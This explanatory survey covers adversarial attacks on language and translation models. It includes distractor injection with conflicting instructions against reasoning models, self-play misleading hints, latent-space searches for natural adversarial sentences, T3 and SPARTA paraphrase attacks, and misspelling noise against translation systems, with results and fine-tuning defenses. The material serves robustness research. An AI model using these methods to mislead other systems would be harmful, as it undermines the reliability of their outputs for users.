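Fine-tuning worked much better for Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*. Their distractors are more aggressive than irrelevant text, because each one gives the model a different task, such as a logic puzzle, and an instruction that conflicts with the original question. They trained four open models on about 5,100 good answers to prompts with such distractors, and then on 1,500 pairs of a good and a bad answer. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge.

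| Model | No distractor | Distractor, before training | Distractor, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0% | 4.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3% | 13.7% | 60.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 7.2% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 30.2% | 39.0% |

Three of the models recovered roughly two thirds of what they had lost, while DeepSeek-Llama-8B recovered about a quarter. Nearly all the benefit came from the good answers. Qwen-3-8B reached 55.8% with those alone, but 4.9% with the pairs alone.

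The result may differ from Lee and colleagues' because a competing instruction is easier to learn to disregard than a lookalike document, which a model has to judge by its content. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also filtered their training answers heavily for quality. But they drew the training and test distractors from the same categories, including competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. BiDAF had seemed to resist distractors almost completely when Jia and Liang tested it on ones like those in its training data, so these gains may not carry over fully to other kinds.

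### A model that writes its own distractors

A fixed set of distractors can also lose its effect as a model learns to handle it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, avoid this by training a single model in two roles. In one role it writes a misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and in the other it solves the problem, both with and without the hint. The reward for a hint h on problem q is the damage it does:

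R(q, h) = p(q) − p(q, h)

Here p(q) is the share of attempts that succeed without the hint, and p(q, h) is the share that succeed with it. If the model solves a problem in all eight attempts without the hint and in five of eight with it, the hint's reward is 0.375. If the model never solves the problem without the hint, the reward can't be positive, so the training favours hints that cause failures on problems the model can otherwise solve. The solver is rewarded for correct answers both with and without the hint, and as it improves, the hints have to improve too.

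This addresses a difficulty Jia and Liang faced in 2017, when producing new distractors throughout training was far too slow. Changing the hints during training also seems to matter. When the model wrote the hints before training and they stayed fixed, the share of training steps in which hints lowered the solver's score by more than five points fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. When the hints evolved, that share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%.

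The clearest benefit was on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 58.0 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 13.8 to 22.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 56.7 to 63.9 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget helped less. The better of two such methods brought Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 53.7.

Resistance to irrelevant text improved only modestly. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added distractors to three other tests and measured how many points Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost. The average loss fell from 10.46 points to 8.06. The loss on general knowledge questions nearly halved, from 9.39 to 4.91. But the loss rose slightly, from 2.96 to 3.05, on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences, the test most similar to Shi and colleagues'.

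The hints themselves may explain this. They are usually arguments that start with a valid step and then introduce a false one, such as a symmetry that the figure in a geometry problem doesn't have. Learning to check an argument for errors is different from learning to ignore an irrelevant fact about a neighbour's shampoo. The hints also lowered the average accuracy of much stronger models that had played no part in the training, from 39.6% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such an argument might mislead a person as well, so these losses are weaker evidence about the effect of irrelevant text than NoisyBench's are.

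### Which models the figures describe

Most of these numbers come from models from 2025 or earlier. NoisyBench covers Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and other 2025 models, and the masking experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. The rates may be quite different for the leading models of late 2026, just as the rates for BERT and XLNet differed from those for the reading systems of 2017.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test of the model of the same name, which dates from November 2026. The model answered factual questions from memory, with each question given either alone or alongside documents that did not contain the answer. The documents cut its scores by 30% to 40%, but by only 10% after it was trained on questions with irrelevant context. The size of the original drop suggests that progress in general ability has not by itself removed the problem, at least for a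 base model, which has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant.

A small change in the average score can also hide a larger effect of irrelevant context, as *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) points out. If added text makes ten correct answers wrong and corrects ten others, accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed. Sometimes the changes are mostly in one direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, reports that irrelevant text usually made them answer "yes" less often.

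## Searching a generative model's latent space for natural sentences

AddSent's distractors are fluent only because crowdworkers correct them, and AddAny's strings aren't sentences. Zhao and colleagues wanted fluent text without handwritten rules or human editors, so they used a generative model. Their method replaces a sentence instead of adding one. It turns the original sentence into a vector, then generates new sentences from slightly changed versions of that vector until one changes the tested system's answer.

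"Generating Natural Adversarial Examples" argues that natural examples explain more about a classifier, because it doesn't normally receive images with calculated noise added. For example, the paper's method makes a network read a handwritten 5 as a 3 by dimming the digit's vertical stroke. In a small study, people judged such changes more natural than those made by the fast gradient sign method 78% of the time.

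### A generator, a critic and an inverter

The generative model is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. "Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks during training, not to adversarial examples. The generator G turns a random vector z into an image or a sentence. The critic C sees both real examples and the generator's output, and learns to give the real ones higher scores. Zhao and colleagues used a more stable variant called a Wasserstein GAN:

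min_G max_C E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

Here x is a real example, z is a vector drawn from a normal distribution, and E stands for the average. The critic is trained to widen the gap between the two average scores, and the generator is trained to close it. If the critic's score can't change too steeply from one example to the next, the widest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far the generated data are from the real data.

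A generator only works in one direction, from vector to example. To start from a given example, Zhao and colleagues also needed its vector, so they trained a third network, the inverter I:

min_I E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

The first term is small if the generator can rebuild x from the vector the inverter assigns to it, and the second is small if the inverter recovers the vectors the generator used to make its own examples. L measures the difference between the original and recovered vectors, and λ, which was 1, balances the two terms.

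With these networks in place, they define a natural adversarial example x* for a classifier f:

x* = G(z*), where z* is the vector z̃ closest to I(x) for which f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

The search is a black-box method that needs only the classifier's answers. Unlike AddAny, it doesn't need probabilities. It doesn't need the correct label either, because the definition of an adversarial example used here requires only that the answer change, even if the new answer is correct.

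### From words to vectors and back

The generator in a GAN learns from gradients passed back from the critic. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. A text generator has to choose words, and a tiny change in its weights usually doesn't change which words it chooses, so it gets no useful gradient from the critic.

The adversarially regularised autoencoder, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, introduced, gets around this by running the GAN on vectors instead of words. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector called a code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the sentence from that code. Training repeats three steps:

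1. The encoder and decoder learn to rebuild real sentences.
2. A critic learns to tell the codes of real sentences from codes that a generator makes out of random noise.
3. The encoder and generator learn to make the two kinds of code indistinguishable.

The third step is meant to arrange the codes smoothly, so that a vector near a real sentence's code also decodes to a sensible sentence. Zhao, Kim and colleagues first tried to make the codes follow a fixed normal distribution, but the model produced too little variety. They got better results with a generator that learned the distribution.

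In the model that Zhao and colleagues built on this design, the encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the inverter turns that code into a latent vector of 100 numbers. To produce a sentence, the generator turns a latent vector into a code, and the decoder turns the code into words. They trained the model on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford entailment corpus, so its output is almost entirely short descriptions of everyday scenes.

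Small moves in latent space from "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" produced "Some dogs are running on a grassy field" and "A dog is running down a trail". The model also turned a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage into sentences about a man with an acoustic guitar, an accordion or an elephant. The generated sentences are grammatical and resemble the originals, but most of them describe a different scene.

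### Two ways to search

Zhao and colleagues' simpler search moves outward from the original vector in thin shells. It draws N random vectors at distances between 0 and Δr, uses the model to generate a sentence from each, and runs the classifier on every sentence. If no prediction changes, it repeats this at distances between Δr and 2Δr, and so on. It stops at the first shell where a prediction changes and returns the closest vector that changed it. For text, they used N = 100 and Δr = 0.01.

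The faster version, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range and narrows it:

1. It draws N vectors at distances between a lower limit l, which starts at 0, and an upper limit r.
2. If some of them change the answer, r becomes the distance of the closest one and l returns to 0. If none does, l moves halfway towards r.
3. When l and r are less than Δr apart, it checks thin shells inward from r and stops after a set number of failures in a row.

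An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the shell search finds nothing in its first 56 shells, and in the next, between 0.56 and 0.57, a few sentences change the answer. It has used 57 × 100 = 5,700 queries. The hybrid search might start with an upper limit of 1 and proceed like this:

| Range searched | Closest vector that changes the answer | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0 to 0.72 |
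| 0 to 0.72 | none | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| 0.36 to 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 to 0.57 |
| 0 to 0.57 | none | 0.285 to 0.57 |

Five more failures raise the lower limit to about 0.561, which ends the narrowing after nine rounds. If the search then stops after five empty shells, it has used 14 rounds, or 1,400 queries, about a quarter as many. Zhao and colleagues report the same fourfold speedup, with similar results.

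### Is an adversary guaranteed?

Zhao and colleagues write that both searches are guaranteed to find an adversary, and that its distance is an upper bound on the distance of the closest one. The upper bound is sound, because if a search finds a vector at a distance of 0.57 that changes the answer, the closest such vector can't be farther away.

The guarantee that a search will find anything is weaker, because it depends on whether the generator can produce a sentence that changes the classifier's answer. If a classifier labeled every hypothesis neutral, the shell search would run forever and the hybrid search would end without a result. Even with an ordinary classifier, the hybrid search can succeed only if its starting range is wide enough.

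Random sampling can also miss nearby adversarial examples. If 1% of the vectors in a shell change the classifier's answer, the chance that 100 random draws miss all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The search then moves outward and reports a larger distance. A classifier with rare errors may therefore look more robust than one with common errors at the same distance.

The inverter is another source of error. If the model rebuilds the original sentence imperfectly, the search starts from a different sentence, and some of the measured change comes from the reconstruction. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's vector for each input improved the results.

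### Distance as a measure of robustness

Zhao and colleagues proposed the distance to the adversary, Δz = ‖z* − I(x)‖, as a way to compare classifiers without labelled data. They expected more accurate classifiers to need larger changes before giving a different answer. For textual entailment, they tested three classifiers on 1,260 sentences, altering the hypothesis but not the premise. The simplest classifier averages a sentence's word vectors. The second, an LSTM, reads the words in order. The third, TreeLSTM, was one of the best systems of its time and also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

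| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance | Share of sentences for which it had the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector average | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

Ranking the three classifiers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but three is a small sample. For images, average distance also correlated strongly with accuracy across 80 networks that classify handwritten digits.

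But the correlation can't hold for every classifier. One that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of about a third, yet its distance is unlimited because no change to the input changes its answer. The measure gives a high score to any classifier whose answer is hard to change, even if the cause is overstability, the fault that Jia and Liang found in reading systems. The distances also depend on the generator, so they can only be compared between classifiers tested with the same generator.

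A short distance in the latent space doesn't ensure a small change in meaning either. If the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, as the training encourages, a typical vector of 100 numbers has a length of about 10. The average distance for TreeLSTM is then less than 3% of that length, but people often saw a clear difference between the sentences.

In a pilot study, people compared original and altered hypotheses for 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question. They judged 86% of the hypotheses altered to fool the LSTM grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%. Each figure is rough because it is based on about 80 judgements, but the gap in similarity is large. The altered sentences were least similar to the originals for TreeLSTM, the best classifier and the one for which adversarial examples would be most informative.

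### When the correct label changes too

In the study, Zhao and colleagues didn't ask whether the original label was still correct. They acknowledge that they assume it is when the change is small enough, and that some larger changes may move an example into another class. They add that the fast gradient sign method has the same problem when its noise is strong. A researcher can reduce that noise, however, while the latent search keeps moving outward until the answer changes.

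One published example pairs the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" with the original hypothesis that the man is walking his dog, which contradicts it. Another pairs "The man walks among the large trees" with the original hypothesis that he is lost in the woods, which is neutral towards the premise.

| Premise | Classifier | New hypothesis | Change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
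| Grilling | Word-vector average | The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction to entailment |
| Grilling | LSTM | The person is walking a dog. | contradiction to entailment |
| Grilling | TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race. | contradiction to neutral |
| Trees | Word-vector average | The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction to neutral |
| Trees | LSTM | The man is crying in the woods. | neutral to contradiction |
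| Trees | TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed. | neutral to contradiction |

Three of these are clear errors. A man being at a grill doesn't imply that he is walking past a dog or with one, and a man among trees may well be crying.

The other three are doubtful or not errors. A man walking among large trees is not in a bed, so TreeLSTM's new answer, "contradiction", is probably right. The word-vector classifier was wrong about the original sentence and right about the altered one. "A man is winning a race" probably contradicts the scene at the grill, but a reader who takes "a man" to be someone else could call it neutral.

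The same doubt applies to the images. To change one classifier's label from "church" to "tower", the method sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower, so a person might agree with the new label for some of these pictures.

A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the correct label changed, so every "adversary" found for it would be invalid. The measured distance would then be how far the search had to go to reach a sentence with a different correct label. As classifiers improve, more of the search results are likely to be invalid in this way, which would explain both the larger distances and the lower similarity for TreeLSTM. The distances can still help rank classifiers, but they can't be treated as distances to an error unless someone checks the labels.

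The examples are useful because they make classifiers err, but this also makes them difficult to check automatically. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) points out that text generated for this purpose is hard to label correctly.

### Probing Google Translate

A translation system doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so Zhao and colleagues had to define "a changed answer" differently. They used a pass-or-fail test of the translation, which they call a probing function, and searched for the nearest sentence whose translation passes. They tried two such tests on Google Translate's English-to-German translations in October 2017.

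One test checked whether the translation contained "stehen", the German verb for "stand". The search started from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" and arrived at "A man and woman stand on the bench". Google correctly translated this as "Ein Mann und eine Frau stehen auf der Bank". The German verb changed because the English verb had changed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such results reveal no weakness in the system, and suggest using them to learn a language.

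The other test, designed to find errors, passed only if the English sentence contained two given verbs and the translation lacked one of them.

| English sentence found by the search | German translation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting in a living room eating. | Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen. | eating |
| A man walking down a street playing. | Ein Mann, der eine Straße entlang spielt. | walking |
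| She is cooking dressed for a wedding. | Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit. | dressed |

These are real mistakes. In the first, the translation merges the verb and the room into a noun, so people are sitting in a "living-room meal". In the last, the English describes a woman cooking while dressed for a wedding, but the translation has her cooking for a wedding. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Google's system often dropped English verbs ending in "-ing", but they give only a handful of examples and no error rate. Some of the English is also awkward, as in "A man is laughing walking down the ground", which a human translator might struggle with too.

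Google's translations of the original sentences also had errors. In the sentence about people eating in a dim restaurant, it left "dim" in English and combined the German verbs ungrammatically. The search may therefore have moved from one faulty translation to another, though only the new one omitted the verb.

The second test succeeds because it identifies errors by comparing the translation with the new English sentence, so the new sentence doesn't have to mean the same thing as the old one. The entailment search has no such check, because the correct label of the new pair is unknown.

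### Text GANs and ordinary language models

Zhao and colleagues expected their method to improve as GANs improved. They chose GANs partly because GANs often made sharper pictures than other generative models, but GANs didn't have a similar advantage for text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) compared several text GANs with ordinary language models, which learn to predict the next word of real sentences. The ordinary models did better and were easier to train.

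The comparison depends on temperature, a number by which a language model divides its logits before converting them to probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring words, which makes the text more fluent but more repetitive. Many papers on text GANs had measured only the quality of individual sentences. On one such test, where lower scores are better, the best published GAN scored 6.91 and an ordinary language model scored 9.40. The ordinary model scored 5.50 when its temperature was lowered to 0.4, and 4.58 when it was close to zero. But at a temperature of zero, such a model writes the same sentence every time, so sentence quality alone is not enough to judge a model.

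Caccia and colleagues therefore compared the models at many temperatures and measured both quality and variety. At any level of variety, the ordinary models produced better text, even though the researchers had tuned their own GAN with 300 trials for each dataset and the ordinary model with only a sixth as many.

They tested GANs that generate words, not the autoencoder that Zhao, Dua and Singh used, so the result doesn't measure the quality of that model's sentences. But it removed much of the reason to expect better text from GANs. *InitialGAN* (2022) describes a text GAN that outperformed ordinary training without pretraining. Its training is slow because it has to generate each sentence word by word, which limits its use on large datasets.

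### Adding the generated text instead of replacing it

Several later methods still searched among vectors but used the results differently. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) combined this search with Jia and Liang's approach by adding the generated sentence to a paragraph and leaving the rest unchanged.

T3 uses an autoencoder that follows a sentence's grammatical tree. To attack a question such as "Who ended the series in 1989?", it first makes a statement with a false answer, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", and encodes it. It then looks for the smallest change d to the resulting vector z that achieves its goal:

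min_d ‖d‖ + c · g(z + d)

Here g is low when the system gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change small. T3 is a white-box method that uses gradients to find d. For this question it produced "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the system changed its answer from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump.

Wang, Pei and colleagues tested two versions of T3 on the same number of SQuAD questions as Jia and Liang. In one, the attacker chooses the false answer. In the other, the attacker chooses only where the false answer appears in the added sentence, and the search can change its words. The F1 scores are as follows.

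| System | Original | AddSent | T3, chosen answer | T3, chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.6 | 52.6 | 47.3 | 33.2 |
| BiDAF | 70.6 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 17.6 |

These results come from a version that changes the vectors of individual words. Changing one vector for the whole sentence produced better language, which people preferred in about 70% of comparisons, but it was less effective. BERT still answered 49.1% of the questions exactly right, compared with 29.3% under the word-level version.

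T3 keeps changing a sentence until it shares no words with the sentence that contains the answer. Two sentences can conflict without sharing a word, so this doesn't guarantee that they are compatible, as Wang, Pei and colleagues assume. When people answered the questions with T3's sentences added, their score fell from 91.0 to between 82 and 83. People lost more on AddSent, which Wang, Pei and colleagues count in T3's favour. But most of that loss came from AddSent counting only the worst of several scores, so the comparison doesn't show that T3's sentences mislead people less.

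*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* reuses the adversarially regularised autoencoder but trains it on a large collection of general text. To find a universal trigger, the method starts from 256 random vectors, uses gradients to improve each one within a fixed distance of its starting point, and picks a phrase that is effective and fluent. People judged 44% of the resulting texts natural, compared with 23% for texts with Wallace and colleagues' triggers and 83% for unaltered text.

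On entailment, though, the attack has the same problem with labels as the 2017 search. Adding one phrase, about women taking a photo last month, to the start of entailed hypotheses lowered accuracy on them from about 90% to 0%. But a premise about dogs that doesn't mention women or photographs no longer entails the longer hypothesis, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

### Changing only what shouldn't matter

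*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) criticised latent search for producing sentences unrelated to the originals. In its examples from the 2017 method, "two friends waiting for a family together" became "the two workers are married", and a sentence about a girl playing became "a white preforming is lying on a beach". The starting sentences are also odd, so they may be imperfect reconstructions by the autoencoder.

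CAT-Gen instead changes a property of the text that shouldn't affect the correct answer. To test a classifier that labels product reviews positive or negative, it rewrites a review to be about another type of product. It tries every available type and keeps the version that makes the classifier least confident in the original label. For example, it turned a positive review of a knife into a review of a phone case, which the classifier labelled negative.

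These examples fooled other systems more often than word replacements did. After Wang, Wang and colleagues retrained the same kind of classifier, it got 49.3% of the old CAT-Gen examples right, compared with 83% to 85% of the examples from two word-replacement methods. Training on CAT-Gen examples raised accuracy on new ones to 92.5%, compared with 51% to 53% after training on the word replacements.

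Some of the apparent errors may again come from changed labels. The original knife review said the owner "only switched" because of boredom with the old one. The new version changed this to "only problem", which sounds more like a complaint, but Wang, Wang and colleagues assumed that the sentiment had stayed the same. Varying the product type is better than moving in an arbitrary direction in a latent space, although the program that rewrites the review can still change more than the product.

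### Latent search in 2025 and 2026

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent successor to the 2017 method. It tests systems that receive a picture and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and have to mark the object that answers it. The method looks for a paraphrase of the question that makes the system mark the wrong area. Like the 2017 method, it replaces the original sentence with a new one and needs only the system's output.

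SPARTA generates its sentences with SONAR, an autoencoder, instead of a GAN. SONAR has about a billion parameters, and its training included translation. It reconstructs the test questions well, with a BLEU score of 72 out of 100, so the search starts from a sentence close to the original.

The search is also less random. It draws 32 vectors around a centre μ, turns them into questions and measures how much the marked area overlaps with the correct one. It then moves the centre towards the vectors that did the most damage, using reinforcement learning. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

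average overlap + λ · ‖μ − z₀‖²

where z₀ is the vector of the original question and λ sets how strongly the search is held near it. The overlap is the area that the marked and correct regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

Zinkovich and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the paraphrase passed an automatic check and reduced the overlap by at least 10% of its original value. SPARTA succeeded on 24% to 45% of 300 questions from one dataset, depending on the system. PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the question repeatedly, succeeded on 14% to 30%. On a second dataset, PAIR did better than SPARTA against one of the six systems. PAIR had ten attempts per question, while SPARTA tested 32 candidates at every step, so part of SPARTA's lead may come from having more attempts.

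The automatic check only partly addresses the problem that Zhao, Dua and Singh left open. To pass, a paraphrase had to get the highest score from a language model and be similar to the original sentence by a separate measure. When Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs by hand, only 67% of the paraphrases that had passed were valid, so the success rates are probably too high for every method. Zinkovich and colleagues also acknowledge that SPARTA doesn't guarantee valid paraphrases and that some sound unnatural.

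Latent search also works on speech. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) change the vectors that a text-to-speech model uses for individual speech sounds to make a recognition system transcribe the wrong words. They report a success rate of 98% without access to the recognition system's gradients. Validity is easier to define for speech, because the text given to the speech model is the correct transcript as long as people can still hear those words.

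For images, GANs remain in use. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), Nesmachnow and Toutouh searched the latent spaces of two GANs by combining and randomly changing the most successful vectors. Their success rates reached up to 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects. Their GANs receive the intended class as an input, so each picture comes with a label. But the search favors pictures for which the classifier's output is split between classes, and some of those may also be ambiguous to people.

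Other image methods use newer generators. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found eighteen papers on image classifiers but only four on text and language models.

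GANs seem to have largely fallen out of use in this role for text. SPARTA kept the latent search but replaced the GAN with a large autoencoder, and many other methods don't search a latent space at all. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) uses pretrained language models to refine its attack's changes to a text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) returns to replacing single words. One of its examples changes "Congress Passes Bill" to "Senate Passes Bill" and "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier" in a news story about space tourism.

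## Misspelled and scrambled text in machine translation

Latent-space search often changes a sentence's meaning, so the old answer may no longer be correct. Spelling errors carry less of this risk because readers can usually still understand the sentence. Belinkov and Bisk used such errors to test translation systems for oversensitivity. If two letters in a German word are swapped, a good system should still produce the same English sentence. In their black-box method, a program alters the source text without querying the system or searching for its weak points. The system then translates the altered text, and BLEU scores the output against the original human translation.

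Some researchers had expected translation systems that process text character by character to cope well with misspellings. *An Efficient Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2016) presents translating misspelled words as a new ability of such systems. In *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*, Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016) described their system as robust against a few spelling mistakes. In their one example, it correctly translated "Warum solltne wir nich Freunde sei?" as "Why should we not be friends?", while a system that used subword tokens lost the "not".

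### Three translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that differ in how they read the source text:

- **char2char**, the system from Lee, Cho and Hofmann, reads a sentence as one long string of characters and writes its translation character by character. Its filters respond to patterns of one to eight characters, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response within every stretch of five characters.
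- **Nematus** reads and writes subword tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words consist of several.
- **charCNN** reads whole words but computes the vector for each word from its letters, using a design from Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*. It has 1,000 filters, each six letters wide, and writes whole words.

Belinkov and Bisk used existing versions of char2char and Nematus, but trained charCNN themselves on TED talks, which also supplied the test sentences. This probably gave charCNN an advantage, so small differences between the systems mean little. The German test set had about 1,400 sentences and 26,000 words.

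### Synthetic noise and natural noise

They made four kinds of synthetic noise, shown here on the word "noise".

| Kind | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie |
| Middle scramble | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Full scramble | Shuffles all the letters | iones |
| Keyboard error | Replaces one letter with a neighbouring key | noide |

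Swaps and middle scrambles apply only to words of at least four letters. The other two apply to every word.

For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected people's real mistakes. The French ones came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia revisions and a collection of learners' texts, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They turned each collection into a table of words and their recorded misspellings. They then replaced every word in the text that appeared in the table with its misspelling, chosen at random if there were several.

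The German table covers only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 errors each. But many of these words are common, so the program changes 40% of the words in the German test set. It changes 41% in the French test set and 51% in the Czech. Longer German words are less likely to be in the table, and the program changes only 25% of those with more than four letters.

### Results

The table gives the BLEU scores for German to English.

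| System | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |

All three systems lost more than half of their score under every kind of noise. One swap per word lowered Nematus's score from 34.22 to 3.39, and one keyboard error per word lowered it to 0.61. At 0.61, the output has almost nothing in common with the human translation. The results for Czech were similar. For French, Belinkov and Bisk tested only charCNN, whose score fell from 42.54 to 10.52 with swaps and to 17.42 with natural errors.

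Reading individual letters helps a little. With natural errors, char2char and charCNN, which do this, keep about 40% of their German scores, while Nematus keeps 31%. But neither of the first two is nearly as robust as the example about friends suggested, even though the share of misspelled words was similar, at a third in that sentence and 40% in this test.

The columns differ in how many words they alter. Full scrambling applies to every word, while natural errors leave about 60% of the German words intact, so the higher scores for natural noise don't show that a human mistake does less damage than a swap. Among the synthetic columns, keyboard errors affect short words such as "der" and "in", which swaps leave alone. This may partly explain why Nematus does worse with keyboard errors than with swaps.

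Unequal amounts of noise may also explain why Nematus scores higher with scrambled middles than with single swaps, although scrambling sounds more severe. Randomly shuffling the two middle letters of a four-letter word leaves it unchanged half the time, while a swap normally changes it.

Few real texts have errors in two words out of five, let alone in every word. Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of German words they altered, and found that even small amounts of noise substantially reduced translation quality.

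### A gentler test seven months earlier

Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith had reported similar failures in April 2017 in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*. They compared two German-to-English systems, one that took subword tokens as input and one that took characters. Both produced subword tokens as output and were trained on the same collection of texts, so the comparison is fairer than the one between Nematus and char2char.

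Heigold and colleagues scrambled the middles of words, as Belinkov and Bisk did, but made their other changes less often. In one test they swapped neighbouring letters with a probability of 5% at each position. In another they replaced 5% of the characters with random ones, or about three errors in every ten words if words average six letters. They also retrained both systems on a mixture of 50% clean sentences, 20% with swaps, 20% with random characters and 10% with scrambled words.

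| Test text | Subwords, clean training | Subwords, retrained | Letters, clean training | Letters, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| Swaps, 5% | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Random characters, 5% | 16.1 | 22.5 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled middles | 3.6 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20.0 |

At these lower noise levels, random characters lowered the letter-based system's score by 9 points, compared with 15.5 for the subword system. After retraining, swaps lowered the letter-based system's score by only 1.5 points, and it did as well as before on clean text.

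The same pattern appeared in morphological tagging, where a system labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical form. All three kinds of noise lowered a letter-based tagger's accuracy from about 95% to about 80%, and training on noisy text brought it back above 90%.

### Can people read the altered text?

Belinkov and Bisk based the middle scramble on a well-known scrambled internet text, which says that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place, and attributes this finding to Cambridge University. They gave a German version to a native speaker who didn't know the text. The speaker translated it without trouble, although 22 of its 32 words were scrambled, including "Reiehnfogle" for "Reihenfolge" (order).

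None of the systems translated the scrambled German correctly. Char2char's output twice described Cambridge University as one of its own most important features. Nematus copied most of the German into its English output. CharCNN translated the university's name but continued with "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Google Translate also produced nonsense when Belinkov and Bisk tried it in February 2018.

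One reader and one famous sentence are weak evidence that the whole test is valid. Belinkov and Bisk also cite psychological research, including an experiment by Rayner and colleagues in which jumbled letters slowed reading by only 11%, but they note that most of this research concerns English. They had no strong evidence either way about full scrambling and included it as an extreme case. A reader may well be unable to work out a long German word from its shuffled letters.

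Even a small change can destroy information. Heigold and colleagues give an English sentence in which swaps turn "on" into "no" and "$10.74" into "$1.074". A reader can work out the first from the context but not the second. Some of the natural German errors are real words, such as "zieht" (pulls) for "sieht" (sees). A system that outputs "pulls" translates the written word correctly but not the word the writer intended.

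### Correcting the spelling first

If misspellings cause the damage, a spell-checker might repair it. Belinkov and Bisk used Google Translate to translate texts with natural errors, then corrected the texts with Google's spell-checker and translated them again. They accepted the checker's first suggestion for every mistake it found.

| Source language | Clean | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
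|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell-checking recovered about a third of the lost translation quality in German and less than a fifth in French. In Czech it made the translations slightly worse. The checker often offered a single correction in French and German, but a long list of word forms in Czech, where the first suggestion was more likely to be wrong.

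A person who picked the best suggestion from each list would presumably have done better. Frequent errors also make correction harder, because a checker that relies on neighbouring words will often find that those are misspelled too. Still, the test shows that an automatic spell-checker of the time did not easily solve the problem.

### Why one wrong letter breaks a subword token

Nematus divides words by byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted from a method of data compression. It builds a vocabulary from the training text as follows:

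1. It splits every word into letters and adds a mark for the end of the word.
2. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol.
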